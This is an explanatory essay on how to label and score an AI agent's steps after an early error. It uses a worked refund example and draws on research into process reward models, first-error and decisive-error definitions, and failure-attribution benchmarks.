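# How to judge an agent's actions after it has made an error

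## Why steps that follow an error are hard to score

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as opening a web page or querying a database. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Many tasks take a dozen steps or more, and an early mistake affects the later ones. For example, an agent that opens the wrong customer record may handle that record correctly at every later step and still fail the customer. Researchers disagree about how to score those later steps, and their rules can give the same step opposite labels.

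### Runs, steps and labels

A *run* is the full ordered record of one attempt at a task: the agent's written reasoning, its actions, and what the environment sent back. Most papers call it a trajectory or a trace. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the run up to step $t$ as

$$\tau_{\le t} = (o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \dots, (r_t, a_t, o_t))$$

Here $o_0$ is what the agent sees at the start, and each later triple holds the reasoning, the action and the resulting observation at one step. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next step, and it takes the goal $g$ and this whole record as input: $a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$. An early mistake spreads because a wrong order, once in the record, is part of the input to every later choice.

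A *step* is the unit of a run that receives its own label, and its boundaries are partly a matter of convention. Work on mathematics often splits a solution at its line breaks. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,000 human-labelled runs by tool-using agents, counts each message from the agent as one step. A *step label* is a verdict on one step, such as "correct" or "incorrect". The *overseer* is the person or model that labels, scores or monitors a run.

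An overseer can also use an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final result is right. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training set-up, in which every intermediate step earns zero and a single score comes at the end. Developers can instead train a *process reward model* (PRM) to score each step.

Step labels have three main uses. One is to train a judge. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 mathematics solutions, trained a PRM on them, and had it pick the best of many candidate solutions. On a set of recent science and mathematics exam questions its pick was right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a judge that had learned from final answers only. (The two judges had quite different training sets, so the gap is not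 purely an effect of the labels.)

Labels can also affect the reward used to train the agent. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a model write 96 candidates for each next step, used a PRM to choose among them, and trained the model on the resulting solutions. When that model reached the correct answer, its solution contained at least one wrong step 3.8% of the time, compared with 19.8% for a model trained on final answers alone. However, the PRM-trained model also had the advantage of starting from human-written solutions.

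The remaining use is to watch an agent while it works. The monitor in *AgentTether* (2026) checks the agent whenever a tool returns a result or the agent writes text, and it can insert a correction before the agent continues.

### A refund with two endings

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived damaged and asks for a refund. The order number is 4417 and the kettle cost 60 euros. A customer-service agent handles the request:

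1. It opens the customer's account.
2. It opens order 4471 by mistake. That order is for a toaster that cost 40 euros.
3. It checks the shop's policy for 40-euro refunds.
4. It looks up the customer's preferred refund method.
5. It drafts a 40-euro refund.
6. It compares the item in the draft with the complaint, sees the mismatch, and opens order 4417.
7. It refunds 60 euros.

In a second version, the first five steps are the same, but the agent submits the 40-euro refund at step 6 and the run ends.

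Step 2 is the *first error*, the earliest wrong step in the run. Steps 3 and 5 are *dependent steps*, because they use the 40-euro figure that step 2 produced. Step 4 comes after the error but doesn't depend on it, because the refund method belongs to the customer's account and would be the same for any order. Step 6 of the successful ending is a *recovery*, which removes the error before any money moves.

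The first five steps are identical in both runs, but an outcome reward scores them as part of a success in one and a failure in the other. Uesato and colleagues trained their outcome-supervised judge on labels of this kind, giving each step the label of the final answer. Under such labels, opening the wrong order would count as correct in the run that ends well, and opening the right account would count as incorrect in the run that ends badly. Some of this noise averages out over many runs, but within a single run the reward does not distinguish step 2 from step 1.

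Labelling each step separately works for the step that contains the error, but the steps after it are harder to label. The standard example comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of mathematics solutions in which experts marked the earliest error. A solution computes x = 2 where the right value is x = 3, and the following lines apply valid algebra to the wrong number. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of those lines debatable and ask annotators only for the earliest error. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) go a little further in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* and call the individual correctness of such steps "ill-defined".

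*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, instead labels later steps according to how they use the error. Suppose an early step wrongly reports a dog's bark. A later step that merely restates earlier reasoning can still count as correct. A step that uses the bark to choose an answer counts as wrong, and its label attributes the fault to the misheard bark rather than to bad reasoning. The label on a step like step 5 therefore depends on the labelling convention as well as on the step itself.

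### Four questions behind one label

Part of the disagreement comes from asking one label to answer several questions at once. For steps 3 to 5 of the refund the answers come apart:

| Question | Step 3: check the policy for 40 euros | Step 4: look up the refund method | Step 5: draft a 40-euro refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | The policy is real, but the amount is wrong for this request | Yes | No, the kettle cost 60 euros |
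| Does it follow from what the agent believed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it help the task? | Only if the same policy covers 60 euros | Yes, step 7 needs it | No |
| Should the agent have noticed the error by then? | Arguably | Arguably | Yes |

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers grade written reasoning, makes similar distinctions. Its four criteria are whether a step is factually true to the information given (groundedness), whether it contains no error of inference (validity), whether earlier steps supply what it needs (coherence), and whether it contributes to the right answer (utility). The survey treats these criteria as independent in the sense that each has a different aim, though one step can fail several.

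The agent's record contained both the order page, with a toaster at 40 euros, and the customer's message, with a kettle and the number 4417. Step 5 follows from the order page but conflicts with the message, so its score in the "follows from what it believed" row depends on which parts of the record the overseer takes as its premises. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to check it. Under that definition, step 5 passes, because the amount and the item both come from the page the agent opened.

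"Did it help" can also mean more than one thing. Lee and Hockenmaier note that some researchers mean progress along a known correct solution, while others mean the chance of reaching the right answer from that point on. Step 5, drafting the refund, isn't part of any correct solution. But it put the item's name in front of the agent just before the agent made the comparison. If the draft prompted that check, it may have raised the chance of success, but we can't tell from a single run whether it did.

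Only one question, whether the agent should have noticed the error, has no counterpart in Lee and Hockenmaier's list. Fan and colleagues come closest when they instruct models that label runs to avoid hindsight and judge each step only on the information available at the time. Under that instruction, an agent isn't blamed for what it could not have known. Steps 3 to 5 still aren't excused, because the evidence of a mismatch was in the record as soon as the wrong order opened. If the customer had mistyped the order number as 4471, opening that order would have been right, and the toaster on the page would have been the agent's first sign of a problem.

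Even when the evidence is in plain view, it is unclear how soon an agent should check. One step of delay seems forgivable and three steps less so, but any cut-off is a judgement call. It is also unclear which step should be marked as wrong. The lookup at step 4 is fine in itself, but the agent should have done something else first, and it is awkward to record that omission in a label on the lookup.

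The label definitions in wide use combine these questions. Lightman and colleagues tell labellers to mark a step positive if it is appropriate in context, reasonable, correct, easy to verify, and moves towards the solution. A step is neutral if it meets every condition except progress, and negative otherwise. A negative step may therefore be false, or it may be true but skip too much working for the labeller to check. Fan and colleagues use one number to cover truth, hindsight and progress. They give +1 to a step that is factually correct on the information available at the time and clearly advances the task, 0 to a neutral or exploratory step, and −1 to an incorrect or harmful one.

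This scheme has a rule that carries a −1 forward to steps that depend on a mistake. Two human experts labelling the same run under the scheme agreed on 89.1% of steps. This high agreement shows that annotators can apply the rule consistently, but it is much weaker evidence that the rule gives the right verdict on a step like the draft refund.

There is decent evidence that the questions differ in practice, and that a judge trained to answer one may not be good at another. Among the hardest problems in Zheng and colleagues' collection, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step. Lee and Hockenmaier report that PRMs trained on the chance of reaching the right answer are significantly worse at spotting invalid steps than PRMs trained on validity labels, even with the same underlying model.

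### What changes when steps are actions

Most of these conventions come from written mathematics, where a wrong line does no damage beyond the page and the writer can replace it. Fan and colleagues stress that tool use is different, and give wrongly sent emails and deleted files as examples. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are still possible, so the damage from that action includes all its later effects.

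How bad this is depends on the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which analyses agents that receive new information mid-run, sorts actions into four kinds: those that change nothing, those with an exact undo, those the agent can compensate for only with some loss, and those that are permanent. Steps 1 to 4 of the refund only read information. The agent can delete the draft in step 5. Submitting the wrong refund, as in the second ending, probably calls for compensation: the shop can pay the missing 20 euros and repair the toaster's record, but it will have used staff time and annoyed the customer. If the system has also emailed a confirmation, sending that email is permanent.

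The draft and the submission follow equally well from the same false belief. An overseer who asks only whether a step follows from its premises would give them the same score, although only the draft is harmless. An overseer who watches only dangerous actions would miss the opening of order 4471, which is information gathering. *AgentTether*'s check for drift from the user's intent is least sensitive to information-gathering actions and most sensitive to destructive ones.

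An agent in an unfamiliar system may also need to try things to find out what works, which is why Fan and colleagues included a neutral label. Whether an action is an error can then depend on its purpose. Opening order 4471 would have been a reasonable check if the agent had done it to see whether the customer had a second damaged item.

Unlike written algebra, the environment also responds to each action, and the response can expose the mistake. In one run that Duan and colleagues describe, an agent looking for flights selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA" into it. It recognises the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopens the airline's site to resume the search. An overseer can see when this agent noticed its mistake, but of the 725 errors in their data that agents resolved by themselves, 172 had no identifiable point at which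 the agent recognised the mistake.

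## Finding the step where the run went wrong

To score the steps after an error, an overseer first has to locate the error. Researchers use several definitions of the step to look for, and in some runs these definitions apply to different steps.

### Three definitions

The simplest target is the first error, as in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics solutions. Nothing that happens later in the solution affects the answer.

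Someone debugging an agent usually wants something else, because a failed run can contain mistakes that did no harm. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, therefore defined the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success. Write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run $\tau$ fails and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step $t$, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone, and call the resulting run $\tau^{(t)}$. Then

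$$\Delta_t(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad t^* = \min\{t : \Delta_t(\tau) = 1\}$$

and $t^*$ is the decisive error. (Zhang and colleagues study teams of agents that take turns, so their version also records which agent acted at step $t$.)

A third definition is the point of no return, the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. It depends heavily on the environment, since an action is only a point of no return if nobody can undo it.

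The refund example separates all three if we add another ending. In this one, the agent opens the right order at step 6, as in the successful version, but types 600 instead of 60 at step 7. We assume that a submitted refund is final.

| | Agent refunds 60 euros | Agent refunds 40 euros | Agent refunds 600 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error | Step 2 | Step 2 | Step 2 |
| Decisive error | None, the run succeeded | Step 2 | Step 7 |
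| Point of no return | None | Step 6 | Step 7 |

In the 40-euro run, opening the wrong order is decisive, but the agent could have recovered at any point before it submitted the refund. In the 600-euro run, opening the wrong order is also the first error, but it isn't decisive because the agent undid it before making the typing mistake.

Repaired mistakes like this seem to be common. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. Of the 331 that were not the decisive error in their run, the agents later repaired 205 (61.9%). Another 104 persisted to the end, and 22 stayed in the run without affecting anything, such as a miscount of search results that no later step used. The 61.9% is a rough figure, because the annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as an error and less well on what became of it.

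One of their examples is a 49-step run in which a customer wants to change an airline booking on a 200-dollar budget. The earliest mistake their software detected is at step 9, where the agent's flight search ignores the hours the customer asked for. The next turn produces a suitable flight anyway. At step 25 the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires the same cabin for all flights in a booking. Several payments then fail, and the agent hands the customer over to a human. The human annotators chose step 25 as the decisive error.

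### Who finishes the corrected run?

The "step 7" in the last column of the table rests on an unstated assumption about how the run would have continued after the correction. Somebody has to supply that assumption because the definition depends on a corrected run that never took place.

Zhang and colleagues stipulate that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that a flawless agent finishes the run. Step 2 of the 600-euro run is then decisive after all, because if it were corrected and a flawless agent took over, the customer would get 60 euros. The same argument works for any failed run in which the task was still solvable at the first error, so under this reading the decisive error is the first error.

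I doubt that anyone labels runs this way, and the published instructions suggest that they don't. Qi and colleagues adopt the same definition but tell their annotators not to choose mistakes that the agent later corrects. Zhang and colleagues say their annotators pick out the most severe mistakes, and they admit that judging severity can be subjective.

*RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead specifies that the original system runs again from the corrected step. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but the result also depends on the system's habits and on chance. If the agent types an extra zero once in a hundred refunds, a fresh run from step 2 will nearly always succeed, and step 2 will look decisive only because the agent got another try at step 7. If the agent misreads the amount field every time, the fresh run will also fail, leaving step 7 as the decisive error.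 Telling these cases apart requires repeated runs both with and without the correction. The decisive error depends on both the run and who or what continues it, so replacing the agent with a stronger one can change which step is decisive.

Runs with several errors are a further problem for the formula. If correcting any one of the errors would rescue the run, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. But suppose the agent opens the wrong order and also selects an expired card, which it would select again on a second try. If only the order is corrected, the payment is declined, and if only the card is corrected, the payment is for the wrong amount. No single correction rescues the run, so no step satisfies the formula.

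*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to runs where no single correction recovers the right outcome. In these runs, the decisive error is the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In one example, a team of agents has to find the character missing from a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, a web-browsing agent returns incomplete definitions of the language's operators. At step 9, the coordinating agent passes them on unchecked, and at step 12 another agent invents a solution from them. Wang, Wang and colleagues judge that correcting step 8 or step 9 would help but not fully resolve the failure, and choose step 12 as the decisive error.

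The extension needs a measure of partial failure, and this part of the method is less convincing. A language model simulates the outcome of a partly corrected run, and a program scores how closely the text of that outcome matches the right answer. This might work for a long written report, but it is a poor measure for a refund, because "40 euros" and "60 euros" are nearly the same text.

Another option is to leave out runs that may contain several mistakes. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) collected failed runs by coding agents and kept only those that failed exactly one test, since several failing tests may reflect several mistakes. This cut their collection from 364 runs to 102. Accuracy figures on the remaining runs therefore apply to simpler failures.

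### Ways to search

An overseer can read a run from the beginning and stop at the first mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested this method with a language model as the judge. They compared it with showing the model the whole run at once and with repeatedly asking it which half of the remaining steps contains the mistake. In three of their four settings, the model named the right step most often when it read forward. It was better at naming the right agent when it saw the whole run at once, perhaps because identifying the agent requires an overview.

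Someone who reads forward to find the decisive error can stop too early. In the airline run, a careful reader would stop at step 9. Qi and colleagues instead follow each mistake to the end of the run. Their software accepts a mistake only if it can quote both the wrong statement and whatever that statement contradicts. It groups repeated signs of the same mistake and checks whether the agent resolved it. It then discards mistakes that did not affect the outcome, but keeps a resolved mistake if it used up more than half of the run. In the airline run, the software found 15 contradictions, grouped them into nine mistakes, kept four, and picked step 25 as the decisive error.

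An overseer who traces backwards from the failure will skip most repaired mistakes without this bookkeeping. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) labelled failed runs of coding agents by hand this way in *CodeTracer*. The annotator starts at the failing test, finds the step that produced the failure, asks which earlier decision led to that step, and repeats this until the earlier steps contain no error. In the 40-euro refund, the payment came from the draft, the draft from the order page, and the order page from opening 4471. The account before that was the right one, so the search ends at step 2. In the 600-euro refund, the search ends immediately at step 7, because the agent had the right order open. The annotators also had a reference solution, access to the software environment, and up to 15 runs of the same task to compare. An overseer of a deployed agent will usually have none of these.

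Backward tracing follows information from one step to the next, so it can miss failures that don't spread this way, such as an agent repeating the same useless search until its budget runs out. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore search for loops separately. Their method takes up to two candidate steps from the backward trace and up to two from the loops. A language model then judges which candidate step, if corrected, would have prevented the failure. On a set of short runs, removing the loop search lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 33.3%.

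*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map the dependencies across the whole run, somewhat as Mukherjee and colleagues link each line of a mathematical solution to its premises. Some links come from the format of the run, such as the link between a tool request and its result. Others record that a later step used an earlier fact. The model then lists suspicious steps and traces where each one's error came from and what became of it. For each plausible cause, it considers whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether the run would have succeeded if it had.

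In one run, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, and another agent compares two rankings at step 16. The answer at step 19 is that the rankings share five films, but the correct number is six. The table included the sixth film, *Demon Slayer*, and the comparison left it out, so Deng and colleagues' method identifies step 16 as the source of the error. The links between steps seem to matter a good deal, since accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues hid them from the model at the final decision but gave it the same candidate steps and evidence.

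In both of these methods, a model only predicts how the corrected run would have gone. Wang, Xie and Huo tested a sample of their human labels by actually correcting the runs. For 30 runs, the annotators corrected the step they had blamed, without consulting the reference solution, and let the agent continue from there. All 30 runs succeeded, so correcting those steps was sufficient, which is decent support for the labels. The result doesn't rule out that an earlier correction would also have worked, or show how often the agent would have succeeded on a second try without a correction.

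### How often the search succeeds

Researchers have tested most methods on Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues published with their definition. Of these, 126 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built system and have up to 130 steps. In 2025, the best average accuracy with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. Three papers from October 2026 report much better results. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method identified the exact step without access to the correct answer to the task.

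| Method | Short runs (automatic teams) | Longer runs (hand-built system) | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 | – |
| Best 2025 result, Zhang and colleagues | 16.6 | 8.8 | – |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0 | 32.8 | – |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4 | 33.3 | – |
| Deng and colleagues | – | – | 52.7 |

The 2025 judge did worse than chance on the short runs. Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4o, so their improvement comes from the search procedure, not a stronger model. Jin and colleagues instead feed each run to a language model, record the model's internal activity at each step, and train a small network to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the decisive error.

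Finding the wrong step is still hard in long runs. Deng and colleagues identified it in only 17.2% of the runs with 33 to 130 steps. Qi and colleagues reached 24.4% on coding runs that averaged 120 steps, compared with 17.4% for the best of the seven models they prompted directly. Much of the difficulty seems to be in choosing between candidate steps. The labelled step was among Deng and colleagues' final candidates in 83.2% of the Who&When runs, but the model picked it in only 52.7%.

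Artificial errors are easier to find. *Who&When Pro*, a later collection, contains runs in which researchers inserted an error. Deng and colleagues score 80.3% on a sample of its text runs, and Jin and colleagues score 91.4% after training on other runs from the same collection. An inserted error has a known position and may look out of place, so I don't expect these figures to hold for mistakes that agents make on their own.

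Near misses are common, and how much they matter depends on the use. With the same underlying model, Deng and colleagues' method lands within three steps of the label in 71.7% of the Who&When runs. A model that simply reads the whole run manages 68.5%, although it finds the exact step in only 17.9%. (In a ten-step run, a margin of three steps covers most of the run, so both figures are flattering.)

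An approximate location of the error may be enough for advising an agent that is about to retry a task. Qi and colleagues gave agents written feedback on their failed runs and let them try again. Average success across three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with feedback from their method, and to 87.3% with feedback from a plain prompt that asked for the decisive error. Labeling individual steps requires a more precise location, because an overseer who places the refund's error at step 5 instead of step 2 will mark opening the wrong order as correct.

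### Where people disagree

These scores depend on the human label being right, and people often find the decisive error hard to identify. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours on their 184 runs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

Qi and colleagues measured agreement on their own collection, TrajErrBench, with three annotators per run. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.91 on 400 customer-service runs and 0.67 on coding runs, but the coding figure leaves out the hardest cases. The annotators labelled 110 long coding failures, and on 24 of them, about a fifth, no two annotators chose the same step, so there was no majority answer for a judge to match. Qi and colleagues calculated kappa on only the other 86. The annotators had also seen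 suggestions from three language models, which may have increased their agreement.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from carelessness or fatigue, but some comes from cases that the definitions leave open, such as exploration. Wang, Xie and Huo tell their annotators to mark a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction. An agent that tries several hypotheses hasn't made an error yet, even if some of them are wrong. Suppose the refund agent can't read the order number clearly and opens 4471 to see what it contains. Under this rule, opening the order isn't an error, but the draft at step 5 is, because there the agent commits to the toaster's price. An annotator without the rule might well choose step 2. The rule is easier to apply if the run includes the agent's written reasoning. Two annotators using this rule reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 before discussion.

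Another open case is a step that is true but unjustified, such as a correct intermediate result that a mathematical solution states without a valid argument. An automatic proof checker that only tests whether the statement can be proved will accept the step, and will place the first error later or find none. A human who expects each step to follow from the ones before it will mark this step as the first error. A judge that follows one of these conventions will therefore lose points on a test that uses the other, even if it applies its own convention correctly.

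An agent's guess can be right by luck. If the agent had guessed the right character at step 12 of the Unlambda run, the run would have succeeded and would contain no decisive error. An annotator looking for the first unsupported step would still have marked the guess as wrong.

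## Labelling up to the first error and no further

Once an overseer has found the first error in a run, the approach that takes the least work is to stop judging steps individually. This is common practice in work on mathematical reasoning. Versions of it differ in what they record for the steps after the error.

### What to record after the error

For about 95% of their labels, Lightman and colleagues had labellers read a finished solution from the top and stop at the first step they marked negative, so later steps got no label. An overseer who treated the refund this way would mark opening the account as correct and opening order 4471 as wrong, then stop. Steps 3 to 7 would have no label, however the run ended.

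Uesato and colleagues label every step before the first major mistake "correct", and that step and every later one "incorrect". Their annotators see the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and identify the first step with a major mistake. A step counts as a major mistake if it expresses incorrect information, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Opening order 4471 meets the second condition. The page shows accurate information about a toaster, but the agent has to leave it to refund the kettle.

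Uesato and colleagues define those labels as whether the steps *so far* are correct. "Incorrect" at step 4 therefore means only that the run contains a mistake by step 4, which is true. It is easy to misread the labels as verdicts on single steps and conclude that looking up the customer's refund method at step 4 and opening the right order at step 6 were mistakes.

Jia and colleagues make this explicit by labelling *prefixes*, where a prefix is the run from its start up to some step. Let $y(\tau_{\le t}) = 1$ if the first $t$ steps contain an error and 0 if they don't. Adding steps can't remove an error from the record, so

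$$y(\tau_{\le t+1}) \ge y(\tau_{\le t})$$

and a prefix that contains an error stays wrong for good. The label of the whole run is the largest of its prefix labels, which is also the label of its last prefix.

For the version of the refund that ends with the right 60 euros, the labels are:

| Step | Leave later steps blank | Mark later steps wrong | Label the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the account | Correct | Correct | No error so far |
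| 2. Opens order 4471 | Wrong | Wrong | Contains an error |
| 3. Checks the policy for 40 euros | – | Wrong | Contains an error |
| 4. Looks up the refund method | – | Wrong | Contains an error |
| 5. Drafts a 40-euro refund | – | Wrong | Contains an error |
| 6. Opens order 4417 | – | Wrong | Contains an error |
| 7. Refunds 60 euros | – | Wrong | Contains an error |

The last two columns change at the same step but have different uses. An overseer who adds up the "wrong" marks counts one misread number six times. The prefix labels aren't meant to be added up, because they all repeat a single fact about the run.

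Prefix labels also make it possible to train a judge without any step labels. Jia and colleagues use only the correctness of the final answer. Their judge estimates, for each prefix, the chance $p_t$ that it contains an error, and a weighted average turns these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t \qquad\qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

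Prefixes that look more suspicious get more weight, and the constant $\alpha$ controls how much more. Taking the largest $p_t$ would match the definition more closely, but it failed in their preliminary tests. The last prefix alone determines the label of the whole solution, so the judge learned to assess only that prefix and gave meaningless scores to the others. The weighted version was better at finding first errors in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics solutions. Its average F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, was 40.2, while the best of five other methods trained on the same underlying model scored 38.1.

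This method assumes that if the answer is right, no step contains an error, so it would treat every step of the 60-euro refund as free of error. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer, and they set self-correction aside in the main text of their paper.

### Why Lightman and colleagues stopped there

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error partly to keep their comparison of step labels with outcome labels simple. For a correct solution, both kinds of label show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that a mistake exists, and the step labels add only its location. Labels on later steps would have given the judge trained on step labels a further advantage.

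Counting the possible labels for a seven-step run shows the size of that advantage. An outcome label has two possible values. A first-error label has eight, because the first error can be at any of the seven steps or there may be no error. Labelling every step right or wrong gives 128 possible combinations.

In their most controlled experiment, Lightman and colleagues used a large PRM in place of human labellers. It labelled the same solutions in two ways: step by step up to the first step it classed as wrong, or with a single verdict on whether every step was right. They then trained small judges on each set of labels and had them choose among 500 candidate solutions. The judges trained on step labels chose significantly better at every training set size. The two sets of labels differed only in whether they gave the location of the first error, so this is good evidence that including the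 location helps train better judges. By design, the experiment did not test whether labels on later steps would have helped further.

Their other reason is that finding the first mistake adds little work. Without an answer key, a labeller can only establish that a solution is wrong by finding a mistake in it, so the labeller finds the first mistake while checking the solution and can stop reading there. In an early phase, Lightman and colleagues had tried continuing past bad steps. Labellers rated several alternatives for each next step, and could write their own if all of them were wrong. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen acceptable step. This often led to long series of reasonable statements that made little progress, or to bad steps that needed constant correction.

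Neither reason depends on the later steps being wrong or their correctness being meaningless. Jia and colleagues call the correctness of later steps "ill-defined" and cite Lightman and colleagues, but that claim is much stronger than saying that labelling those steps would complicate a comparison and cost more.

Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, are more neutral about this choice. They treat every step after an error as incorrect in their own analysis, but say that how to label such steps is "up to inductive bias", meaning the assumptions a learning method makes where its data don't settle the answer. They add that if the judge is perfect, the choice doesn't affect a whole solution's score. That score is usually the product of the step scores, so a zero at the first error makes it zero whatever comes later.

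Because real judges make mistakes, the scores they give to later steps can matter. Suppose a judge gives the wrong step a score of 0.6 when it should be near zero, and three more steps follow. The product of the scores is about 0.51 if each later step scores 0.95, but about 0.08 if each scores 0.5. A judge trained only up to the first error has no training examples of the steps after one, so its scores for those steps are guesswork, and they could decide which of two flawed solutions ranks higher.

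Feng and colleagues also define an error differently from a human annotator. They count a step as correct if at least one successful solution contains it together with the steps before it. The first error is therefore the step after which the agent can no longer succeed, rather than its earliest mistake. Opening order 4471 counts as correct because the 60-euro run includes that step and succeeds. In the version where the agent submits the wrong refund, the first error is the submission at step 6, assuming that nobody can reverse it.

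### The chance of a first error

A judge that is unsure where the error is can spread its suspicion over several steps. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, do this with a method they call Conditional Reward Modeling. Let $z$ be the step at which the first error occurs. The judge estimates

$$h(t) = \Pr(z = t \mid z \ge t)$$

which is the chance that step $t$ is wrong, given that every earlier step was right. The chance that the run is still free of error after step $t$ is then a product:

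$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(k)\bigr)$$

The probability that the first error occurs at step $t$ is $S(t-1)\,h(t)$, where $S(t-1)$ is the probability of completing the first $t-1$ steps without an error, $h(t)$ is the probability of an error at step $t$ given no earlier error, and $S(0) = 1$.

Suppose the judge assigns 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10 to the first three steps of the refund.

| Step | Chance of an error here, given none before | Chance that the first error is here | Chance of no error so far |
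|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the account | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2. Opens order 4471 | 0.40 | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 |
| 3. Checks the policy for 40 euros | 0.10 | 0.57 × 0.10 = 0.057 | 0.57 × 0.90 = 0.513 |

The judge rates opening order 4471 as the step most likely to be wrong, but considers it slightly more likely than not that all three steps are fine. The 0.10 for the policy check assumes that the agent had opened the right order, so it applies only to a hypothetical case if the overseer knows that the agent hadn't.

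Training gives the judge little guidance on the steps after the first error. For a failed solution with a known first error, one part of the training objective rewards the judge for placing the first error at the labelled step, and this part leaves out the later steps. Another part pushes the product of all the steps' estimated chances of being correct towards zero. This can raise the estimated chance of error at later steps, but the effect weakens once the judge has found the labelled error, because the product is then already close to zero.

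Labels that locate the first error are valuable even in small amounts. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained judges with different shares of these labels and had each judge pick the best of 128 solutions for each competition mathematics problem. The judge trained without these labels picked a correct solution for 38.2% of problems. That rose to 47.6% with a tenth of the labels, 55.0% with half and 56.6% with all of them.

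The meaning of the product depends on what counts as an error. Zhang, Shan and colleagues define an error as entering a state from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer, so $S(t)$ at the last step is the chance of success. If an error is any mistake, including one the agent can undo, $S(t)$ at the last step is only the chance that the agent made no mistakes. Suppose the refund had only the three steps above and the agent repaired half of its mistakes before the end. The chance of success would be 0.513 plus half of the remaining 0.487, or about 0.76.

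$S(t)$ can also never rise. When the agent opens order 4417 at step 6, the judge can at best set $h(6)$ to zero, which leaves the product unchanged. The same limit applies when developers use the method to train an agent, because the reward for a step is $\log(1 - h(t))$, which is zero at best. In Zhang, Shan and colleagues' training run, phrases such as "let's check" became more frequent as accuracy improved, even though such a reward might be expected to discourage an agent from checking its work. This is only weak evidence that the model was correcting more errors, since a model can write "let's check" without finding anything.

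### Does anything follow from a falsehood?

There is also a logical argument for ignoring the later steps. A step after an error amounts to the claim that if the earlier lines are right, this one is too. In elementary logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. At least one earlier line is wrong, so P is false and the claim is true whether or not the new line is right. Every later step would therefore pass, so labelling those steps would give no information.

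One of the flawed solutions that Lightman and colleagues print is a good test. In a class of 30 students, 20 scored 80, eight scored 90 and two scored 100, and the task is to find the average. The solution correctly writes the total as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2. It then "simplifies" this to 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100, which is wrong. From there it correctly computes a total of 2,500, divides by 30, and answers 83.33. (The right total is 2,520 and the average is 84.)

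The argument confuses the truth of a conditional with the validity of an inference. Suppose another solution made the same bad simplification but then added up the numbers to 2,600. "If the simplification is right, the total is 2,500" and "if the simplification is right, the total is 2,600" are both true conditionals, because the simplification is wrong. But a grader who checks the addition is judging whether the inference is *valid*, meaning that the conclusion could not be false if the premises were true. The numbers 1,680, 720 and 100 add up to 2,500, so the first solver made one mistake and the second made two.

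In mathematics, though, the argument is stronger, because the bad simplification could not have been true. There is no possible situation where it is true and the conclusion is false, so by the definition of validity any conclusion follows from it. In practice, a solver who kept both the right total and the wrong one could set 2,520 equal to 2,500, subtract to get 20 = 0, and from there "prove" that the class average is any number.

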